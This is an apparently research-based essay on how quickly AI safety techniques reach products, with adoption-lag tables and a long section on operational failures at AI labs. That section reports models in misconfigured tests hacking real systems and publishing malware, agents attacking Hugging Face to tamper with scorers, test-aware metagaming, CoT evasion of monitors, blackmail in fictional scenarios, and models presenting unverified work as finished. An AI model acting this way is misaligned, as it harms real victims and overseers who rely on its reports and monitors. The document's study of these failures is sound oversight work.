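Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all linked to OpenAI, proposed *debate* for questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a person decides who won. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. In the first experiment, the judge was a weak image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

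Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, described debate as speculative and mostly not ready for use, and expected companies to favour methods that would become useful sooner. Raters could judge most chatbot answers directly, so debate would have made each judgement slower and more expensive for little gain. Debate is also awkward to test. Experimenters hide information from the judge so that they can check the verdict, but a developer who needs debate for a question nobody can answer has no known answer to check the verdict against.

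*Certified robustness* gives a mathematical proof that no small change to an input can alter the output. In the best-known method, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019, a network labels many noisy copies of a picture and the most common label wins. If that label wins with probability *p* when the noise has size *s*, nothing can overturn it with a change smaller than

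*R* = *s* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With *s* at 0.25 and *p* at 97.7%, *R* is 0.5. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method guaranteed the correct label at that distance for 49% of test pictures. A change of that size, spread evenly over a picture, moves each colour value by about a third of one step on a scale of 255. Each guarantee took about 100,000 runs of the network.

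This is even harder for text, because nobody has a good definition of a small change to a prompt. A 2023 method called erase-and-check guards against attacks that add a string of nonsense to the end of a harmful request. It runs a safety filter on the request repeatedly, removing more of the ending each time. If the filter recognises the bare request as harmful, no added ending up to the chosen length can hide it. The guarantee doesn't cover rewording, and each additional check could raise a false alarm.

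*Unlearning* trains a model to forget dangerous knowledge. Delaney and colleagues cite a 2024 method that reduced models to near-random guessing on questions about dangerous biology and hacking, with little loss elsewhere. They did not expect it to make products more useful, apart from letting companies sell them in more settings. The knowledge may also remain in the model, as Shone and Dunlap found for most of the methods they examined in 2026. Companies that serve a model from their own computers can put a filter in front of it instead, and those that release the weights can leave dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did for its open gpt-oss models in 2025. Delaney and colleagues had thought filtering training data would probably work less well than unlearning, because a model might infer the missing facts.

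A related approach from 2026 sends what the model learns from flagged examples into separate parameters during training, and the developer removes those parameters before release. When Africa and Holmes tested it, it suppressed bad behaviour more completely than inoculation did. However, two of three models lost more of what the training was supposed to teach, and some runs ended in incoherent replies.

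*Differential privacy*, an idea from 2006, limits how much any one record can affect a result. Take two sets of training data, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one record, and any set *S* of models that training might produce. A training procedure *M* is differentially private if

P[ *M*(*D*) in *S* ] ≤ e^ε · P[ *M*(*D*′) in *S* ] + δ

with small values of ε and δ. In 2016 Google researchers showed how to train neural networks this way. At each step, the developer caps how far any one example can push the weights and then adds random noise. Google has used a version of this for the next-word models in its phone keyboard since 2022, an adoption lag of about six years.

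Private training is less practical for chat models. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained from the start with differential privacy. Its guarantee uses ε = 2, which means that including any one sequence of 1,024 tokens in the training data can make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A fact that appears in many sequences gets much less protection. Google likened VaultGemma's ability to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Few customers would accept that in a general assistant, and Google offered the model mainly for others to build on.

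### What explains the difference?

| Method | Time to first production use | Effect on the developer's work | Effect on the product | Is success cheap to measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | 3 months | Replaces human labels on harm | Fewer evasive answers | Fairly |
| DPO | 6 months | Replaces the reward model and reinforcement learning | About the same | Yes |
| Deliberative alignment | Before publication | Replaces much human labelling | Safer answers, fewer needless refusals | Fairly |
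| Inoculation prompting | Under 4 months | Changes the training prompts | Probably small | Yes, for known behaviours |
| Debate | None reported in 8 years | Adds arguments to each judgement | No direct gain | Not on the hardest questions |
| Certified robustness | None reported in a major chatbot | Adds many runs per request | Lower accuracy | Yes, for tiny changes |
| Unlearning | None reported in a major chatbot | Adds a training stage | Some lost knowledge | No, because knowledge can be hidden |
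| Differential privacy | About 6 years, in keyboards | Makes training costlier | Clearly weaker model | Yes |

Ease of measurement doesn't distinguish the techniques adopted within months from those never adopted. Differential privacy and certified robustness come with exact guarantees, which none of the quickly adopted methods offer. Companies still rarely use either, because the guarantees cover a narrower risk than most customers care about and cost too much.

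Inventing a method inside a company helps, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for fast adoption. DPO came from a university and spread within months, while debate had OpenAI researchers behind it and did not. Working closely with a model in training seems to matter more. Steen, Le and colleagues recount that Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training, and that the problems it found, including blackmail in fictional scenarios, persuaded the company to improve its safety training. Anthropic says the fixes for blackmail took several months to develop. Before releasing Mythos Preview, the company added training tasks that penalised taking excessive access, which early versions had done in internal use. Changes like these can reach a product without appearing in a paper.

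Benefit to the product explains more of the cases. Delaney and colleagues list usefulness as one of three reasons for companies to do safety research, along with reputation and regulation, and RLHF is their main example. Inoculation prompting shows that a method doesn't have to improve the product much if trying it takes almost no resources. Replacing an existing step also helps adoption, because the developer no longer spends resources on the old one.

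Safety filters and text watermarks don't fit this pattern. Anthropic adopted constitutional classifiers quickly, despite their drawbacks, because its own safety policy required such protection. Several companies now watermark text that they would probably have left unmarked without European law. Rules can therefore lead companies to adopt a technique even without a commercial benefit. No comparable rule has required any of the four slow methods in chatbots, although the European right to have personal data erased might have done so for unlearning.

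Eight cases are too few to show how much each factor matters, especially since the factors tend to occur together. A method that replaces a step usually also saves money, and a company that invents a method usually designs it to fit its own training. The quick cases are also famous partly because they were quick. For each method adopted as quickly as DPO, there may be dozens of published methods that no company ever tried.

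### What publication counts can show

Estimating how often techniques are adopted quickly would require starting from everything researchers publish. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies contributed to 383 of them. Even if companies had adopted 50 of the methods in these papers, most of the papers would have led to no product. But dividing the number of adopted methods by the number of papers would not give a meaningful adoption rate, because many papers measure a problem or explain a behaviour and offer nothing to adopt.

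Delaney and colleagues looked more closely at 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024:

| Topic | Share of the 80 papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 39% |
| Understanding models' internals | 24% |
| Robustness | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 11% |
| Unlearning | 3% |
| Deliberately misaligned models, for study | 1% |
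| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0% |

Human feedback had the most papers and reached every major chatbot, but further down the table the number of papers matches adoption poorly. Interpretability had almost a quarter of the papers when its tools had hardly any role in products. Control had no papers, yet by 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were monitoring their own agents for misbehaviour. Delaney and colleagues also expected research on deliberately misaligned models to progress slowly without outside money, because companies had little incentive to do it. However, Anthropic's work on such a model in 2025 helped bring inoculation prompting into Claude's training.

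The mismatch between publication and use is even clearer for safety filters. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers about moderation and filtering practices in their collection, although companies had been filtering chatbot traffic for years. Their data also have gaps. The InstructGPT paper, which used RLHF to make a general-purpose language model follow instructions, appears only as an earlier version without citations. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies may also withhold robustness work because publishing it would help attackers.

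A 2026 analysis of 521 safety papers and blog posts, mostly from 2023 to 2025, examined whether each one's main result depended on having one of the most capable AI models of its day. A language model was able to score 477 of them. By its scoring, 64.4% of the results relied on no AI model or on one well behind the best, and better models had helped with another 32.9%. The remaining 13 results (2.7%), including deliberative alignment, had needed a leading model.

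The scores are rough, since the analyst labelled ten papers by hand and agreed with the language model on five, though every disagreement was by a single level and none concerned the top category. The figure for dependence on leading models stayed low even when the analyst changed the instructions to favour a higher one. This is decent evidence that researchers can demonstrate most safety ideas without the newest systems. It is much weaker evidence about what happens afterwards, because a small-model result that is ready for a company to use would get the same score as one that fails on a larger model.

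Measuring adoption would mean taking every method published in, say, 2023 and finding out which products it reached, and when. Companies mention some of their methods in announcements and risk reports, but a method's absence from these documents doesn't show that nobody uses it. Strauss and colleagues found signs that companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind, so tracing methods this way may be getting harder.

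## What goes wrong when a working technique is run every day?

A safety technique that works as its paper described can still fail if a company runs it wrongly or measures it badly. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had accidentally let training rewards depend on reasoning text they had meant to leave unscored. Anthropic also found that a misconfiguration had connected supposedly offline tests to the internet, where its models broke into real systems. Some of these faults went unnoticed for months. Measurement has also become harder because models sometimes reason about how a test will be graded.

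### Reasoning text that graders could see

Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer or act. A monitor can check this text for signs of cheating or sabotage, as long as the model has no incentive to make its reasoning look innocent. If a grader sees the reasoning and penalizes a plan to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing the plan down. Developers who want to rely on these monitors therefore try to show graders only the model's answers and actions.

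Anthropic disclosed in its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview that in about 8% of training episodes, the reward had depended on text that included the model's reasoning. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, wrote in its critique *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that the same technical error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had already reported a smaller error in Opus 4.6 that affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, mostly near the end of training, but fixing it had not led the company to find the larger one.

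The larger error would have been easy to find. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% of the graders' inputs contained reasoning, the chance of drawing 100 clean ones would be about 1 in 4,000. Reading examples helps only if the reader knows that the reasoning isn't supposed to be there. The same check would miss an error affecting 1 in 10,000 samples 99% of the time, so small errors need an automated test. A developer can change only the reasoning in a stored episode and see whether the reward changes. Redwood Research, an outsider, guesses that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

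The same critique praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake of grading a model's chain of thought during training. OpenAI later disclosed that it had made the same mistake, after building a system to detect such errors and running it on past training. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (recorded attempts at a task), according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

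OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done little harm. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and a measure of how well monitors could read the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research mostly agreed but pointed out that both checks could miss a small, important change. If the model mentioned a hidden goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marked down only those, that would be 15 trajectories in a million. This is too few to move either measure, but over a very large training run the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%. Outsiders can do little more than guess, because the amount of reinforcement learning OpenAI uses is a commercial secret.

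### Tests that were not sealed off

Companies normally switch off a model's hacking filters when they test how well it can hack, to measure its full ability. The main protection is then isolation from the internet. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which that isolation had failed. One outside partner had built all the tests. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

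Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, a public site where programmers get add-ons for Python, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It had identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped after identifying them as real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran it from the same points. The remaining incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

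Anthropic's first account, in July, described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that the internet was simulated. The company withdrew that view in September. Researchers had edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, and the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that Claude had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that the company had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

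Monitors can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested whether its current safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Claude Fable 5's hacking filters would have blocked all three. But a newer monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack. The model had not hidden its reasoning, but that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

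The incidents were hard to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a batch that also had internet access. It didn't find the January incident involving Opus 4.6 until August. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of an internet connection and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

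Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, which makes them operational failures. They also exposed a gap in its pre-release audits, which had not revealed the potential for misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. In a simulated version built afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were correct, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave in a real environment.

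### When a model recognises the test

OpenAI uses the word *metagaming* for reasoning about how a response will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Metagaming can distort a safety score in either direction, since a model may behave well because it suspects a test, or carelessly because it thinks nothing real is at stake. When a model metagames during a test, OpenAI suggests treating the results as if the model had seen the questions in training.

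For the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI had another model search GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning for metagaming. Sol metagamed slightly more than GPT-5.5 across a set of alignment tests, and especially often on coding tasks with no honest solution. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, counted only explicit statements that a test was checking the model's alignment. It found them in 16% of Sol's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, but cautioned that Sol might be putting test awareness into words less often rather than having less of it. In one of Apollo's tests, Sol also got the purpose completely wrong in about 70% of samples. Correcting a score for test awareness therefore requires knowing both what the model took the test to be for and how that changed its behaviour.

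A model's measured misbehaviour rate can rise simply because it recognises fewer tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the cases it does not recognise as tests and never misbehaves in those it does. If it recognises 43% of the test cases, the measured misbehaviour rate is 1.14%. If it recognises only 16%, the measured rate is 1.68%, almost half as high again, although the model would behave the same in use. An evaluator could discard the cases in which the model mentions a test, but this works only if the model mentions every test it recognises.

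Models may also be getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI tests this by asking them to follow arbitrary rules while reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time and GPT-5.5 0.4%. Both rates are low, and the UK AI Security Institute found no evidence that Sol's control over its reasoning had yet invalidated reasoning-based monitoring. But it found that Sol sometimes anticipated checks on its work and took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid them.

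In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research found when they studied the agents' reasoning. About 700 agents joined the attack, most often to learn how the evaluation was scored so that they could trick or tamper with the scorer. This resembles the reward-seeking that researchers had measured in versions of o3, but with real victims. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%. OpenAI's system card for Sol is dated 9 July, in the middle of the week the investigators studied. In it, OpenAI warned that the model went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 but described the absolute rates as low.

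### Replaying old conversations with a new model

One way to avoid giving a test away is to use material that isn't a test. OpenAI does this with *deployment simulation*, which estimates how often a new model will misbehave before the company releases it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, and remove details that identify the users.
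2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Use automated graders to count each kind of misbehaviour, and look for kinds that nobody has listed.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

Models seem unable to tell these replays from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of simulated conversations to be tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of conventional test cases.

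OpenAI measures a forecast's error as the larger of *p*/*q* and *q*/*p*, where *p* is the predicted rate and *q* is the true rate. The median error for GPT-5-series models was 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The GPT-5.6 system card reports a lower error of 1.2 on an easier task, in which OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and checked whether the simulation reproduced the known rates of forbidden content. For misaligned behaviour, such as misreporting completed work, the median error on that task was 1.5.

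Some forecasts were much worse. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search ("calculator hacking") 1.7 times in 100,000 responses. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They trace most of the largest errors to imperfect imitation of the tools a model uses, and OpenAI can probably improve that imitation. If it had been perfect, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

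Simulation is most useful when a new model behaves differently. Among types of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, it predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7. But across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, simulation was no more accurate on the planned measure than assuming that no rate would change.

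OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a product that handled a billion messages a day, a failure slightly rarer than that could occur almost 5,000 times daily. If a failure happened once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including one. Replaying single responses is also unlikely to show what hundreds of agents would do together over several days. OpenAI therefore still uses deliberate attacks and tests aimed at particular dangers.

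To forecast how agents will behave, OpenAI has another model imitate the tools and files they use. OpenAI used this simulation to predict that Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. It then monitored its own staff's traffic and found an increase of similar size. But it could no longer fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the real rates, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

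### Gaps in coverage

A monitor's published detection rate applies only to the activity it sees. If it catches 90% of the harmful actions it sees but covers 80% of the places where agents work, it catches 72% overall, and fewer if agents find out which places it doesn't cover. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, reports that Anthropic disclosed a case in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without any monitoring.

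*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's outside view of that August report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, based mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR calls its review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The review is therefore credible about the gap between the public and private evidence, but it can't show how much harmful activity the monitoring misses.

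### Each new model restarts the work

Developers have to retrain probes for each new model, but even a monitor that reads ordinary text can get worse when the model changes. OpenAI used impossible coding tasks to test a monitor that reads only a model's reasoning. GPT-5.5 often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though its changes had been applied. Sol more often planned to disclose the problem, then presented unverified work as finished in its final answer, which the monitor does not see. The same monitor therefore missed more of Sol's dishonest answers. On some other tasks, Sol's reasoning revealed more than GPT-5.5's, and the monitor's average performance was about the same for both models.

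Tests also become less useful as models get better at them. OpenAI replaced its standard tests for forbidden content because recent models scored too well on them for the results to show further progress. It built the replacements from cases that its existing models handled badly. Replacing tests this way keeps the results informative but makes it harder to tell from published scores whether a model is safer than one from two years earlier.

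All this has to happen between finishing a model and selling it. Four private companies began attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards on 3 June 2026, just over five weeks before the date on the system card. OpenAI kept changing the safeguards in response, so the final version was tested for less time than that. Investigations after an incident can be even shorter. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face attack, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of their report. METR, however, has at least eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's four incidents.

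### What OpenAI changed after its pause

On 20 September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the rules that now apply:

- **During training:** The most capable models train without a live internet connection, and OpenAI's strongest models continually look for ways out of the isolated environment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
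- **Between stages:** A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release to the public.
- **In use:** OpenAI monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports.

These changes address the summer's faults fairly directly. OpenAI acknowledged that isolated environments alone had not contained its models, so it no longer relies on a single barrier. The 35-second limit starts only when a person or system orders a halt. Claude's attacks during the misconfigured tests came in runs of about 10 to 34 hours, and nobody stopped them. In incidents like these, noticing the problem sooner would help much more than halting the model faster.

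OpenAI also hopes to produce safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks that other safety-critical industries already use. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, said that developers should have to document a model's safety before they continue its reinforcement learning, and that the company was working on a framework for this. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities appear as models grow. Writing a safety case can at least force a team to state its assumptions, such as that a test has no internet connection, and how it checked them.

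### Is this how dependable practice develops?

Developers reply that finding, disclosing and repairing faults is how any complex technology becomes dependable. Anthropic is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what to report and when. OpenAI says its approach to releases is to start conservatively and improve with experience. Without these companies' disclosures, outsiders would know little about most of the faults described here. Punishing companies for disclosing faults would also give them a reason to look less hard for them.

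That reply would be convincing if repaired faults stayed repaired and companies found new ones sooner. The record so far is mixed. After its mistake with reasoning text, OpenAI built an automatic check that covers past and future training runs. Anthropic's wider search found nothing worse than it had already reported, and its newer models did better in the simulated attack. But Anthropic had missed an error affecting 8% of episodes after finding a smaller one of the same kind, and OpenAI had to pause in September because a model had reached the internet again, two months after the Hugging Face attack.

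A company that monitors more will find more incidents, so a count of incidents needs a denominator, such as hours of agent activity under monitoring, and an estimate of how many the monitoring misses. A company could estimate this by planting known faults and recording how many its staff and systems catch, and how quickly. It could also publish forecasts of misbehaviour before each release and check them afterwards without changing the method. OpenAI came close to this with GPT-5.4. It fixed its forecasts before looking at the real rates, but the forecasts reflected a change it had made to the simulation after the model's release.

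Companies would also have to let others see the evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, so auditors have no agreed standard to check a company against. A model may score better on alignment tests only because training has taught it to do well on them. The Decoder reported that, after the Hugging Face attack, METR asked companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

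In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations would work inside the company. They can publish their own conclusions, although OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays. If these assessors keep finding roughly what OpenAI has already disclosed, that will be good evidence for the developers' reply. The closest thing to such a comparison so far is METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, in which METR found the private evidence less reassuring than the public version.

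## How long should one expect a new technique to take?

A technique that changes a step developers already run can reach a product within months, while others have taken a decade or have not reached one yet. After accounting for techniques not yet adopted, the typical time from first demonstration to adoption is about five and a half years for 13 of the techniques covered here. That estimate drops to two years if one disputed start date changes, so it is a poor guide to any particular technique. Dependable use takes longer, and at most one of the techniques has reached it. AI is speeding up research on safety methods, but it is also speeding up the arrival of new models, and developers have to rebuild and retest their safeguards for each one.

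### The dates side by side

| Technique | First demonstration | First production use | Adoption lag | Dependable yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | September 2024 | −3 months | No |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | March 2023 | 3 months | No |
| Constitutional classifiers | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 months | No |
| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | February 2026 | 4 months | No |
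| Direct preference optimisation | May 2023 | December 2023 | 6 months | No |
| Text watermarks | January 2023 | May 2024 | 16 months | No |
| Sparse autoencoders | 2023 | Late 2025, at Rakuten | About 2 years | No |
| Training on human feedback | June 2017 | November 2022 | 5 years 5 months | No |
| Differential privacy | 2016 | 2022, in phone keyboards | About 6 years | Arguably |
| Activation probes | 2016 | January 2026 | Over 9 years | No |
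| Adversarial training | December 2014 | December 2025 | At most 11 years | No |
| Unlearning | 2024 | None reported | Over 2 years so far | Not in use |
| Certified robustness | 2019 | None reported | Over 7 years so far | Not in use |
| Debate | 2018 | None reported | Over 8 years so far | Not in use |

Differential privacy comes closest to dependable use because its mathematical guarantee, though narrow, holds against new attacks if Google has implemented the method correctly.

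### Why a plain average misleads

The average lag for the ten adopted techniques is about three years and eight months, leaving out deliberative alignment, which was in a product before OpenAI published it. None of the ten had a lag close to that average. Six took two years or less, and the other four took more than five.

The average also leaves out the three techniques that have not yet been adopted. Debate has gone eight years without adoption so far, so its lag will be at least that long. Leaving such cases out makes adoption look faster than it is, and so does treating the time elapsed so far as the final lag. The distortion is worst for recent work. Any technique from 2025 that companies have already adopted must have a lag of under two years, because slower ones haven't had time to be adopted.

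A second problem, which is harder to fix, is that the table favors well-known techniques. People remember human feedback because it helped produce ChatGPT, but nobody keeps a list of the methods that appeared in one paper and then disappeared. Even the unsuccessful cases in the table are unusual, since debate and certified robustness are better known than most failed methods.

### Counting the unfinished cases

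Medical statisticians face the first problem whenever a trial ends with some patients still alive. Their standard solution, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses each patient's record for as long as it lasts. Applied to adoption, the estimated share of techniques still unused after time *t* is

*S*(*t*) = the product, over every adoption time *tᵢ* up to *t*, of (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*)

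Here *dᵢ* is the number of techniques adopted at time *tᵢ*, and *nᵢ* is the number still being followed and not yet adopted just before *tᵢ*. A technique whose record ends before it is adopted counts in *nᵢ* until that point and never counts in *dᵢ*.

For the 13 techniques other than deliberative alignment, the calculation goes as follows:

| Time since first demonstration | Unused just before | Adopted | Estimated share still unused |
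|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13 | 1 | 92% |
| 4 months | 12 | 2 | 77% |
| 6 months | 10 | 1 | 69% |
| 16 months | 9 | 1 | 62% |
| 2 years | 8 | 1 | 54% |
| 5 years 5 months | 6 | 1 | 45% |
| 6 years | 5 | 1 | 36% |
| 9 years | 2 | 1 | 18% |
| 11 years | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Seven techniques remain after the two-year row, but only six enter the next row because unlearning's record ends between the two. The records for certified robustness and debate also end before the nine-year row. The share of techniques still unfinished falls below half at five years and five months, which is the estimated median. The median for the ten finished cases alone is 20 months.

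Three estimates of the median for the whole group are defensible, depending on when two of the techniques are taken to have started. The median is five years and five months if activation probes start in 2016, and two years if they start in 2025. If probes keep their 2016 date but human feedback starts with its first use on language models in 2019, the median is three years and two months.

The method also assumes that the unfinished techniques have the same prospects as others of their age. That is doubtful for debate, which companies may never adopt. The share in the last row reaches zero only because the one technique left at that point happened to be adopted, so it gives little reason to expect that every technique will eventually be adopted.

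The calculation also can't include techniques that everyone has forgotten. If there were ten more from 2016, all still unused, the estimated share unused after ten years would be 59% instead of 18%. Even if the 13 techniques were a random sample, the 54% figure at two years would have a margin of error of about 27 percentage points.

The average reliability lag can't be calculated directly because, leaving out differential privacy, none of the ten techniques used in products has become dependable. Together they have been in products for about 21 years. If each had the same constant chance of becoming dependable in any year, and the average wait were seven years, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in that time. An average lag of more than seven years is therefore a reasonable guess, but a rough one, because the techniques are used in the same few companies' products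 and don't succeed or fail independently.

### Medicine, driverless cars and airbags

The best-known figure of this kind comes from medicine, where research evidence supposedly takes an average of 17 years to reach clinical practice. Three estimates came to 17 years, but they covered different parts of the process. Balas and Boren (2000) got 17 years by adding up averages from studies of separate stages. One of those studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and allowing for that range would raise the total to as much as 23 years.

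The evidence for such figures is limited. Most studies of medical lags stop at a published paper or guideline, because those leave records. Hardly any follow a treatment into use. Very long lags are also hard to trace through old records, which may be one reason several estimates stop near the same number. The time needed varies widely between treatments. Among five advances in newborn care, research took 13 years for artificial surfactant, which helps premature babies breathe, and 21 for intravenous feeding.

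Adoption in medicine doesn't prove that a treatment works, either. For 25 years, doctors widely gave heart-attack patients lidocaine as a preventive measure without evidence that it helped.

For driverless cars, as for probes, the lag depends on which demonstration is counted as the first. In 1987 a van built by Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich drove itself along an empty stretch of autobahn. In 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course in a race run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Waymo began charging passengers in the suburbs of Phoenix in December 2018, usually with an employee behind the wheel, and opened a fully driverless service to the public in October 2020. Paid service therefore began 31 years after the van's drive and 13 years after the race. Counting only rides without a human supervisor adds nearly two years to each figure. These dates come mostly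 from the developers' own announcements, and the service covered only one small area.

The airbag better shows what can happen after adoption. John Hetrick patented one in 1953, and General Motors first sold cars with airbags to the public 20 years later, in 1973. But a patent is not a working device, and Allen Breed's practical crash sensor dates only from 1968. General Motors dropped the option after a few years because few buyers wanted it. Mercedes-Benz brought airbags back at the start of the 1980s, and American law required them in new cars from the 1998 model year.

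By then airbags were also killing people. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to front airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes, mostly in cars built before 1998. Manufacturers reduced the force of inflation and added sensors that detect who is in the seat. Later, a propellant in airbags made by Takata turned out to deteriorate in heat and humidity, causing some to fire metal fragments at drivers and passengers, and carmakers recalled tens of millions of the airbags. Even so, NHTSA estimates that front airbags had saved about 50,000 American lives by 2017, based on a statistical model of crashes rather than a count.

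It is fairer to compare medicine's 17 years with AI safety's adoption and reliability lags added together than with the five and a half years alone. A new drug goes through years of trials before ordinary patients can get it, so much of its reliability lag falls before first use. An AI company can put a safeguard into a product first and find out how well it works afterwards. The two figures therefore don't show that AI companies are three times as fast. For nearly every technique in the table, the combined lag is still growing.

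### Fast software and adaptive attackers

Software can be tested and deployed faster than physical products. An AI company can change a filter for all its users in a day, whereas a carmaker has to wait for people to replace their cars. The AI company can also try a new method on a small share of traffic and compare the results within weeks. It doesn't need a factory or, in most cases, a regulator's approval.

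These advantages mostly shorten the adoption lag. When a carmaker tests an airbag in thousands of crashes, the results stay valid because the physics of collisions doesn't change. But evidence for a new AI safeguard goes out of date as attackers read about it and change what they do. Driverless cars fall in between, since they have to handle rare and strange events, but other road users seldom try to make them crash.

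The systems that a technique protects also change. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews threats to generative AI as it moved from writing text to operating software. In the cases it examines, companies released new abilities, and attackers gained new openings, faster than defences appeared. A defence built for a chatbot that only reads and answers doesn't fully carry over to an agent that opens files and runs commands, so part of its reliability lag starts again, even if nobody has found a flaw in the original defence.

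Zhang and colleagues also distinguish security failures, which engineers can often fix technically, from wider harms such as disinformation, where the response depends on platforms, institutions and legislators. Checking watermarks is partly a problem of the second kind because it requires companies to cooperate, and better code doesn't shorten the time that takes.

### Readiness levels

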